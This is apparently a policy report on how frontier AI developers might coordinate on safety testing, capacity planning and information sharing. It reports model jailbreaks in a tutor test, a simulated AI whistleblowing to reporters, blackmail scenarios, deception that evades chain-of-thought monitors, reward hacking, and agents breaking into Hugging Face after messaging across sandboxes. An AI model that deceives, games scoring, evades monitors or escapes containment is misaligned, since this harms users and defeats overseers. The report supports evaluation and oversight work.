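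OpenAI's mathematics-tutor test shows how models' weaknesses can differ. OpenAI told each model to guide a student without giving away the answer, then tried to persuade it to reveal the answer. o3 tended to give in to appeals to authority or kindness, such as a request to help a blind learner. Sonnet 4 resisted those appeals but tended to believe claims that the rules had changed. One calm message from a supposed fellow tutor, who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching, fooled all but one of the models. Someone who tested only o3 would have missed Sonnet 4's weakness and might have thought that a weakness shared by nearly all the models was peculiar to o3.

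It is less clear how much either company learned that was new. OpenAI writes that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen its reasoning models do better in its own tests. The main novelty for OpenAI was the range of situations tested. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude sometimes acts as a whistleblower, and it now found that OpenAI's models occasionally do too. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 ran a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters when executives tried to favour luxury hotels over slums. OpenAI found that the Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's tests provided new evidence on alignment, robustness and how well Claude follows instructions.

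The exercise was much better at finding faults than at ranking the companies. A developer builds its tests around its own models' known weaknesses, so another company's model may do well because nobody has yet looked for its particular faults. Some of the prompts OpenAI used on Claude came from people attacking specific OpenAI models, and Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's problems in mind. An unfamiliar setup can also put another company's model at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-only setup made for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of conversations.

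Even Anthropic's own tests gave conflicting results for o3. It looked as good as or better than the Claude models in most of them, but a second auditing program, which chose its own ways to probe the models, found no such advantage. This is a good reason to run several tests, though one company could run them all.

Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because the exercises take a lot of organising. They prefer publishing test materials for anyone to use. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard software for running them. Both suggestions would save effort but make each developer's testing less independent. If every developer adopts the same published tests, they will all miss the same problems.

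### Attempts to repeat it

OpenAI and Anthropic have since discussed a legally binding successor, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026. According to a summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the draft would give each company API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Both would promise not to keep the other's data.

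Accounts of what happened next differ. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan writes for an investment site and relied on a summary of other reporting, but this account fits better with The Information's use of "neared" and with 华尔街见闻's dating of the talks to earlier in the year.

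By December 2026 neither company appears to have announced a signed pact or a second exercise. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its safety work with Google and Anthropic had been under way for several weeks by September. That work may or may not include testing. ITPro reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, will examine some unreleased models, but Apollo is not a competitor.

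Testing only released models means the tests can't delay those models' release. It also makes surprises less likely, and Bowman and colleagues took some comfort in knowing that customers had already been using OpenAI's models for some time.

### Musk's proposal to test before release

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, suggested in a July 2026 interview that the leading AI developers test one another's models before public release, Fortune reports. They would give one another a week or two of early access to new models and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would act only if someone flagged a problem that the developer was not working to fix.

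Musk went further on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. He wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models with a test harness, a program that runs a model through a set of tests. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he admitted the arrangement might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems than leaving developers to assess their own models. His competitors had not agreed. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* adds that he thought developers could do it quickly and that China would probably agree too. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

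Musk's list has eight or nine companies, so at least seven rivals would test each model. If each rival had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a certain flaw, at least one would catch it 92 percent of the time. In practice, the figure would be lower because their tests would overlap. False alarms would also add up. If each rival had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, about 30 percent of safe models would be flagged at least once.

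Leakage is the most serious objection. Ehsan points out that a tester would learn a model's abilities, guardrails and weak points, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The extra risk is fairly small for a released model, since any paying customer can already question it. Testing an unreleased model also shows the tester what a competitor is about to sell, which may create problems under competition law. Limiting the number of questions and banning testers from keeping data would make distillation harder, but a rival's engineers would still remember what they had seen.

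Developers are wary even of evaluators who don't compete with them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff could carry secrets to competitors. People involved in the talks discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The same companies seem unlikely to admit each other's staff. A developer could run its rivals' tests itself and send back only the scores, but it would then know the questions and could train its model to pass them.

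Rivals would also have a commercial motive to find fault, since they benefit when a competitor is delayed. Musk is partly counting on this when he says that "competitors can keep each other honest". The 2025 exercise is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's report rated o3 as highly as its own models or higher, but no launch depended on that result. Testers could also have a motive to be lenient. Ehsan warns that two leading companies might certify each other, which would make entry harder for smaller firms without making anyone much safer. Requiring testers to publish failures that others can reproduce would help with exaggerated findings, but not with problems that a lenient tester never looks for.

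An outside firm has less reason to be biased for or against a developer. The startup Gray Swan runs the same tests on many developers' released models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

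Musk said that liability "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag. He may see that as an advantage, since it gives the developer a strong reason to fix the problem. Ehsan argues that it also discourages companies from joining, because the first to accept testing acquires a written record of known dangers while those that stay out don't. On that view, only a rule that binds every company would last. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two companies agreed to publish each other's faults in 2025.

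A week or two of delay seems modest, and rivals could test a model while its developer finished its own tests. The workload would be harder to manage. If eight companies each released four major models a year, each company would have to test 28 rival models, about one every two weeks, using staff who would otherwise be studying its own models. Ready-made test programs would reduce the work, but the tool errors in 2025 suggest that testers need time to learn how an unfamiliar model works. A check shortly before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during a developer's own testing, which is when the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

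### Joint papers

Researchers at competing developers sometimes write papers together, which is a lighter form of coordination because nobody has to share an unreleased model or a schedule. In 2025, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper on reading a reasoning model's written working, or chain of thought. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, reading the chain of thought is a fragile but effective way to understand possible scheming.

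The scheming tests in the 2025 exercise revealed a possible weakness in chain-of-thought monitoring. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this plainly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even when it went on to deceive, and OpenAI found its reasoning harder to interpret. A monitor that OpenAI had tuned to o3 might therefore miss deception by Opus 4. If both developers' safety plans relied on reading the chain of thought, a reviewer would need to ask whether each had tested the method on its own models.

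A joint paper usually appears after the researchers have answered their question. It can keep a third team from repeating their work, but it won't show that two other companies are halfway through the same project.

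## Adding up compute, chip and electricity plans

A reviewer can add up developers' capacity plans and compare the total with what suppliers can deliver, because two developers cannot both use the same chip or the same megawatt. This makes capacity plans easier to check in one respect than safety plans, since two developers can run the same safety test and both learn from it. The main difficulty is making sure the total counts each data centre only once.

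### How one project becomes several

A capacity plan is confidential, but parts of it become known as the company carries it out. The developer, or the cloud company that will host its models, tells investors how much it will spend. One company orders the chips, and another, often a property company, may ask an electric utility for a grid connection. An outsider can easily count the same spending, chip order or connection request twice.

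If a cloud company spends $40 billion on a campus and an AI developer commits $40 billion to renting it, adding the two announcements gives $80 billion but counts the same campus twice. The same can happen with megawatts. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*, reports that six of the eight buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, were complete by September, according to Oracle. The research group Epoch AI converts that to 618 megawatts. The campus is also part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, so adding Oracle's capacity to OpenAI's would count those 618 megawatts twice.

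Chip orders can grow without any increase in need. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 AI chips to sell and five companies each need 30,000. If Nvidia divides them in proportion to orders, each company gets 20,000, or two-thirds of what it asked for. A company that expects this will order 45,000 to get the 30,000 it needs. If all five do so, each still gets 20,000, but total orders rise from 150,000 to 225,000 and the apparent shortage grows from 50,000 chips to 125,000.

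Double counting is probably worst in requests for grid connections. Suppose a company wants to build one campus that uses 1 gigawatt, roughly what 545,000 homes in Georgia use on a peak summer day. It asks four utilities for a connection, two in Texas, one in Ohio and one in Georgia, and will build wherever it can get power first. Each utility adds 1 gigawatt to its forecast, so the forecasts together show 4 gigawatts of new demand, at least 3 of which will never appear. If all four utilities build power plants and lines for the campus, customers of three of them may pay for equipment that nobody needs.

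London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains why companies ask several utilities for a connection. A data centre takes two or three years to design and build, and some customers want one in six to nine months, while new power plants and lines usually take longer. A company may not know which utility can connect it first, and asking several costs little. A former senior director at Google told the trade press that there were five to ten times more connection requests than data centres under construction.

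Some duplicates come from different companies. A former head of energy strategy at Meta described technology companies receiving bids from several parties for the same project. If three property companies each hope to rent a campus to the same AI developer, and each files with four utilities, 1 gigawatt of real demand appears as 12 gigawatts of requests. Environmental and consumer groups told federal regulators in 2025 that PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, could not catch even the simpler kind of duplicate, because it had no way to check whether a data centre proposed in one utility's territory was also proposed in another's.

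### Comparing electricity forecasts with chip supply

London Economics International, a consultancy, found a way to test the total without identifying a single duplicate. A data centre needs chips as well as electricity, so if US forecasts imply more chips than the world can make, some of the forecast data centres will not open. The calculation has four steps:

- It added up the data-centre demand that grid operators and utilities expected, using the low forecast where there was a range. These areas cover 77 percent of the US power sector. Demand rose from just under 9 gigawatts in 2024 to 65 in 2030, with about 57 gigawatts of growth in 2025–2030.
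- It estimated the electricity needed per accelerator, including a share for storage, networking and cooling. This came to a little over 1,500 watts in 2025, rising to more than 1,750 by 2030 as chips become denser.
- It divided the growth in demand by the power per accelerator, which gave an average of 5.8 million new accelerators a year.
- It estimated world supply, starting from the 3.85 million data-centre chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19 percent in 2024, 11 percent in 2025, 10 percent a year through 2028 and 7.6 percent after that.

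On these assumptions, the world would make enough accelerators in 2025–2030 for 63 gigawatts of new data centres. Meeting the US forecasts would take about 90 percent of those accelerators. That seemed unrealistic, because the United States had slightly less than half of world demand and other countries were also building data centres.

The 57 gigawatts came from planners' forecasts, and many utilities had already marked down their early-stage requests. Using the raw requests would have made the problem look far worse. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that has opposed new gas plants, paid for the study, but most of the assumptions work against its conclusion. For example, the demand side leaves out almost a quarter of the US power sector.

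The weak point is the 19 percent growth rate for chip supply, which London Economics International took from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. The supply of AI chips can grow much faster than that if foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, give them priority. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024 to $115.2 billion the year after. Higher prices explain some of that increase, but it is far more than 19 percent. The study also left out the chips that Google designs for itself. It made a smaller error in the other direction by assuming that every new chip would go into a new data centre, when some will replace old chips.

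The table keeps the study's demand figures and its supply estimate for 2024, and changes only the growth in supply after that.

| Yearly growth in world supply from 2025 | Accelerators made in 2025–2030 | Share the US forecasts would need |
|---|---|---|
| The study's rates (7.6 to 11%) | 39 million | 90% |
| 20% | 55 million | 64% |
| 27% | 69 million | About 50% |
| 40% | 105 million | 33% |

If supply grows by 27 percent a year or more, the United States could meet the forecasts with roughly its present share of the world's chips. So the study probably doesn't show that the forecasts are impossible. Its method for testing them is good, though, and anyone with better supply figures can repeat it.

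### Turning a developer's plan into chips, memory and power

A reviewer could apply the same conversion to several developers' plans. The result depends mostly on how much power each chip draws and what share of the computing equipment's power goes to AI chips. The table shows how many Nvidia H100s (700 watts each) or later B200s (1,000 watts each) 1 gigawatt could support. It assumes that AI chips use 59 to 76 percent of the computing equipment's power, a range the study took from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and adds 20 percent for cooling and power conversion, as the study did.

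| Chip | AI chips use 59% of computing power | AI chips use 76% of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 700 watts | 702,000 | 905,000 |
| 1,000 watts | 492,000 | 633,000 |

One gigawatt therefore powers between about 490,000 and 905,000 accelerators. If five developers each planned to add 2 gigawatts in 2026, together they would need between 4.9 and 9 million. World supply that year would be about 5.6 million at the study's growth rates, or about 9 million at growth of 40 percent a year. The five plans would then take anywhere from 55 percent to more than 160 percent of world supply, a range too wide to be of much use. If each developer planned to add 6 gigawatts, even the lowest estimate of need (14.8 million) would be well above the highest estimate of supply, and the reviewer could be confident that the plans were incompatible. The test can detect large excesses, but it can detect small ones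 only if the developers tell the reviewer which chips they are buying.

Memory is a separate limit. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Each B200 carries 192 gigabytes of it, so a gigawatt of B200s needs about 94 million gigabytes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 output. A developer that planned on extra memory from Micron in 2026 would have had to take it from another customer.

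Power equipment is also scarce. London Economics International reported in 2025 that a 200-megawatt gas turbine from Siemens took three years to arrive and that GE Vernova's orders ran into 2028. Large transformers took about three years to arrive, and sometimes five. According to the chief executive of the power company NextEra, the cost of a new gas plant had risen from $785 to $2,400 per kilowatt since 2022. At those prices, a gas plant for a 1-gigawatt campus would cost $2.4 billion instead of $785 million.

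A reviewer has to look at the limits on chips, power and memory together, because the tightest one determines how much developers can build in total. Suppose developers plan 16 gigawatts in total for one year, and suppliers can provide chips for 14, power for 12 and memory for 10. At least 6 gigawatts won't open on time. A developer that saw only the chip shortage might pay extra for more chips and then be unable to use them for lack of memory.

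### The Texas queue and the 2026 audit

Texas is making the largest attempt so far to find out how much of the requested electricity demand is real. By August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking more than 1,800 projects that had asked for over 474 gigawatts, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90 percent of the new requests were for data centres. The total had been 438 gigawatts in June, Utility Dive reports.

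The state knew little about these projects. When its Public Utility Commission surveyed 377 companies about water and power, 28 replied. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and said that no data centre could connect to the grid until it was finished. Projects that failed to comply would lose their chance to connect. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand, less than half the queue. Most were projects that ERCOT had been about to study as a first group, known as Batch Zero. The law firm Bracewell (2026) puts the power requested for that group at about 205 gigawatts.

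ERCOT asked more than 250 questions, and 95 percent of the projects had answered by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only 7 percent had responded to the earlier survey, and the threat of losing a grid connection probably explains most of the difference. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 data-centre projects, a larger number than officials had given in August, whether it could publish their individual answers. By 3 December only six projects were open to this. ERCOT's Chad Seely thought exact locations were part of the problem and offered to publish the county instead. Developers were evidently willing to answer ERCOT in confidence but not to let rivals and neighbours read the answers.

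ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission on 17 December. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* reports that Abbott had also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. Kern reports that the regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before the audit was due, and that the first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

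The chip calculation suggests that the projects under audit cannot all open this decade. Their 200 gigawatts would need between 98 and 181 million accelerators. World production in 2025–2030 would be 39 million at the study's growth rates, or 105 million if production grew 40 percent a year. Even with the lowest chip requirement and the highest production, the Texas projects would need 94 percent of the world's new accelerators. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, expressed a similar view in June, when he said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

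Two other checks give an idea of how much might remain:

| Where | Requests | After checking | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power, a utility serving several US states | 190 GW | 24 GW by 2030 | Counted only customers that had made financial commitments |
| Australia | 44 GW | About 6 GW | Independent forecast for the market operator, which treated 6 of every 7 megawatts as "phantom" |

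The first row comes from S&P Global (2025) and the second from Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025). Both checks leave between a seventh and an eighth of the requests, though this may be a coincidence. The American figure will rise as more customers sign contracts, whereas the Australian one is a forecast. If a seventh of the Texas queue were real, that would still be 68 gigawatts, about three-quarters of the state's record demand. Adding the American Electric Power requests to ERCOT's would probably count some projects twice, because the utility also serves part of Texas.

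The audit may reveal less about the AI developers themselves. The Texas Tribune reports that those behind data centres can use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to hide their deals. Abbott told the regulators to find out who owns each facility, but the owner is often a landlord, and working out how much of the queue belongs to OpenAI or Google would require knowing the tenant. The audit also misses data centres that generate their own power off the grid and those in places ERCOT doesn't serve, such as El Paso.

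### Rules on duplicate requests

Texas already had a rule aimed at duplicate requests. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to new connections above 75 megawatts. The law firm Weil (2025) summarises it as requiring a customer to disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that, if approved, would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The version that a Texas House committee approved let customers conceal competitively sensitive details and barred utilities from passing the information to anyone except the commission and ERCOT. Customers would pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that they controlled the site and put up financial security.

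In the example of a campus filed with four utilities, the rule would expose the two Texas requests as duplicates and reduce the total from 4 gigawatts to 3, but the Ohio and Georgia requests would still be counted. The bill as first introduced in the Texas Legislature covered duplicates "inside or outside this state", so Texas would have learned of those requests too. The rule also would not help when three landlords compete for one tenant, because each could truthfully report that it had made only one request. Only the tenant's capacity plan shows that the three projects are alternatives.

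A proposed regulation that Mondaq summarises would require customers to make the disclosure only when they signed an intermediate agreement, and would impose an 80 percent penalty for withdrawing. A separate regulation was meant to keep phantom demand out of ERCOT's forecasts by requiring evidence such as financial commitments and site control. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) expected to adopt it by March 2026.

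No comparable national check seems to exist. Utility Dive reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission concluded that most grid operators' rules for large customers were inadequate and told the operators to write their own to suit regional needs. Under regional rules, operators can catch duplicate filings within one region, but they would miss a company that files in both Ohio and Georgia unless they compared lists. The commission also has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid is mostly separate from those of other states.

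### Suppliers that already see several plans

Each major supplier sees parts of several developers' plans, but none sees everything.

| Supplier | What it sees | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip foundries such as TSMC | Orders for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Which AI developer will use an Nvidia chip, and where |
| Memory makers | Orders for several competing chips | Whether the buyers have enough processors and power |
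| Nvidia | Orders and delivery dates from cloud companies and developers | How many competing chips the same customers are buying |
| Cloud companies | Capacity that developers have reserved with them | Capacity that the same developers have reserved elsewhere |
| Utilities | The size, location and start date of a project | Requests to other utilities, and sometimes the tenant |

Suppliers have a strong reason to detect double orders, since they are left with idle factories if the demand disappears. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that he was nervous about spending $52 billion to $56 billion that year, so he had talked to his customers' customers, the cloud companies, to make sure the demand was real. This is close to a joint review of capacity plans, but one supplier did it for its own benefit. The cloud companies also had a reason to reassure him, because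 they wanted TSMC to build more factories.

Suppliers can also remove the reason for exaggerating orders. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, 1997) recommends that a supplier facing a shortage divide its stock in proportion to past sales instead of current orders. In the earlier example, a company would then gain nothing by ordering 45,000 chips when it needed 30,000. But past sales favour established customers, so a young AI company that was growing quickly would get too few chips.

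Few suppliers would want to tell one developer what they have learned about another's plans. Contracts usually require them to keep orders secret, and a developer that heard its plans had reached a rival would look for another supplier. The knowledge also helps suppliers negotiate. If Nvidia knows a customer has a finished data centre but no chips, it can ask for a higher price. Competition law also restricts what a supplier may pass between rivals.

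Some suppliers have little reason to correct a total that is too high. London Economics International notes that a regulated utility earns a return on the plants and lines it builds and recovers their cost from customers, so it has no strong reason to doubt a forecast of rapid growth. A large customer may have more reason to object. In 2024, Microsoft asked Georgia's regulator to base near-term decisions mainly on mature projects with firm commitments, because it feared inflated forecasts would lead utilities to buy too much carbon-intensive power.

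### Whether companies can invest without knowing rivals' plans

The British economist G. B. Richardson argued in *Information and Investment* (1960) that competing companies cannot invest well if each knows only the market price, because an opportunity equally open to all of them is not a reliable opportunity for any one of them. Suppose customers will pay for 6 more gigawatts of AI computing in 2028, and five developers could each add 3. Two of them should build. If all five build, they will add 15 gigawatts and the price will fall below cost. If each fears that the others will build, nobody will. All five see the same high price today, and none can tell from it whether to be one of the two.

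A company also depends on investments by others that complement its own. For example, a data centre can't earn anything without a power plant to supply it, and that plant will lose money if the data centre never opens. Richardson thought companies managed to invest because real markets depart from perfect competition. Some companies can expand faster than others, customers stay with suppliers they know, and companies sign long contracts or reach understandings with one another. He thought these features, which economists often treated as defects, gave investors some of the confidence they needed.

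Those who trust the market would reply that nobody needs to review the plans. When chips or electricity run short, their prices rise and the least valuable projects drop out. Long contracts connect data centres with power plants, and deposits drive out companies that don't mean to build. The American Electric Power figures support this, since asking for commitments reduced 190 gigawatts to 24 without anyone comparing AI developers' plans. Companies also adjust when conditions change, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it paused three data centres in Ohio.

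Large deposits can discourage companies from filing extra electricity requests. Suppose opening a 1-gigawatt campus a year sooner is worth $1 billion, and an extra request to another utility has a 1 percent chance of making that happen. The request is worth $10 million on average, so a $100,000 fee won't deter anyone. If the company also had to deposit $50 million and would lose 80 percent of it by withdrawing, the request would cost almost $40 million on average, so the company would not file.

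Many deposits are too small or come too late. London Economics International found that some utilities committed customers to paying for as little as 50 percent of the capacity they requested, and that commitments could last only a year. Most customers sign after the utility has worked out what the connection will cost and when it could be ready. Utilities add requests to their forecasts before customers sign because they need to start planning years ahead.

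Deposits also leave part of Richardson's problem unsolved. A large deposit shows that a developer means to build, but not that its plan is compatible with its rivals'. Five sincere developers can each pay for a site and each expect to get a third of next year's memory chips. The chips will eventually go to whoever pays most, but the others may already have half-built data centres. The market reply seems right about duplicates, which contracts can remove fairly cheaply, but Richardson is more convincing about sincere plans that rely on the same scarce supply. A reviewer could help with those plans by publishing only a total, such as the gigawatts all developers expect to add in a given year, which can be computed without revealing anyone's share.

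### Compute for safety work

A developer needs compute to test its models for dangerous abilities and to monitor them in use. The usual public figures, which are spending forecasts, chip orders and grid requests, show how much capacity a company wants but not how much it has set aside for this work. The Texas audit is unlikely to show this either, because the subjects Abbott listed for it were power, water, tax breaks, ownership and effects on local communities.

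OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it anything close to that share. The promise also didn't cover compute secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

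Monitoring is easy to leave out of a capacity plan because the compute it needs grows with use. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute for serving customers and plans to use 95 of them. If a second model checks everything the customer-facing model does, using a tenth as much compute, monitoring needs another 9.5 units. The developer's safety plan and capacity plan would each look reasonable alone, but together they require 104.5 units, so the developer must serve fewer customers, check only part of the traffic or delay other work.

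If a foundry delivers chips late, every developer that depends on it has less compute than planned, and each may be tempted to postpone safety tests to keep its release date. A reviewer could ask each developer how many accelerator-hours it has reserved for testing and monitoring, and whether it would keep that reservation if its chips arrived three months late. Reserving 5 percent of a 1-gigawatt campus for this work would take about 25,000 to 45,000 accelerators, enough that a capacity plan should list them.

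## Industry channels for sharing and common standards

The leading American developers already warn one another about some dangers, such as new ways to get round a model's safeguards. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry founded in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing the standards body mentioned earlier, which would go further by setting common rules for testing and reporting.

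### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what competitors could safely tell one another. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
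- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Suppose OpenAI finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's models. The agreement gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability, so OpenAI could send this one to Google through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential system. Google could then use it to strengthen its defences or write a new test, but not to make its model more attractive to customers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security, including detecting threats, training a model to close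 a known safety gap, and writing internal safety policies.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples and did not say how many items had been shared.

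The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how quickly members pass on what they find, whether every member receives everything, or what happens to a company that misuses a rival's information. They also can't tell whether all six members contribute. Suppose each member finds ten flaws a year, five of which also affect the others' models, and no two members find the same flaw. If everyone shares, each member learns of 25 flaws it would have missed. If one member stops sharing, it still learns of 25, while each of the other five learns of only 20. The Forum acknowledges that sharing depends heavily on trust. Publishing yearly totals for each member would show who contributes without revealing the flaws.

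### Why the agreement leaves plans out

Safety roadmaps, training schedules and capacity plans fall outside the three categories, though some of their contents might still be shared. If a developer warned its rivals that a model in training could attack power grids, the rivals would learn that the model existed and roughly how capable it was. Members have also shared safety protocols, which could be part of a safety plan. But nobody at the Forum appears to be responsible for comparing six companies' plans.

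The agreement also seems to exclude most failed research. A failed project would qualify if it exposed a weakness in a model or a safeguard, but not if the idea just didn't work.

The Forum deliberately chose a narrow scope, arguing that well-defined categories bring together teams working on the same problem and spare them a lot of irrelevant material. A narrow scope also keeps competitors from discussing release dates and capacity, the subjects most likely to cause trouble under competition law. The Forum intends to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. xAI is the obvious American candidate, since it is the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

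### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says that people confuse three activities that need different rules. The last row of this table applies the brief's definitions to the break-in at Hugging Face. It describes what each activity could have involved, not what OpenAI did.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
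| When | Continuously | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who tells whom | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | Usually a developer tells an authority | The developer's teams work with those affected |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Hugging Face example | In May, OpenAI warns rivals that agents in separate sandboxes are exchanging messages | In July, OpenAI notifies a government of the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face shut the agents out and repair the damage |

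The May warning would have been the most useful to rivals, because they could have checked their own sandboxes before anything went wrong. A reporting law might not have required the company to report it, since no break-in had happened yet. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits such early signs better than compulsory reporting. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a duty to report. That is probably true, although companies that would prefer not to report at all also have a reason to say it.

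Under a sharing agreement, a company can share only what it has recognised as important. OpenAI's leaders had missed the significance of the agents' message board, and a better channel to Google would not have fixed that. A reviewer who had read several companies' containment plans might have asked each company whether its agents could communicate between sandboxes, before anyone reported a problem.

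### Model copying and a government centre

Forum members reportedly began sharing information in 2026 about attempts to copy their models by distillation, that is, by training other models on their answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that such copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He said a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier publishes it, anyone can misuse it.

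Sharing could help because a copier can divide its questions among several developers. Suppose it asks three developers 400,000 questions each, and each developer investigates customers who ask more than a million. None of them would notice the copier alone, but if they matched the payment details behind the accounts, they would find one customer asking 1.2 million questions. However, matching could also show each developer who its rivals' customers are, so it is more commercially sensitive than sharing a jailbreak.

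It is also unclear how well copying fits the Forum's published categories. Someone who uses stolen passwords to copy a model is plainly a threat under the agreement, but a paying customer who copies it in breach of the terms of service may not be. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The request suggests that members were still unsure of the legal limits.

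The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in several industries, such as banking, already use such centres to warn one another about cyberattacks. The new centre would warn operators of critical infrastructure about AI-related security threats. As of December 2026, it was unclear how much progress the department had made.

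Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, because trusted relationships take time to create. Meserole heads one such channel, the Forum, and so has an interest in that answer. A new channel would also serve organizations outside the Forum, such as hospitals and water companies, that need to know about attacks. Neither channel seems designed for sharing developers' plans.

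### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second is that the Hugging Face break-in showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

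Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

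- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer admits a team of them, which checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for rivals.
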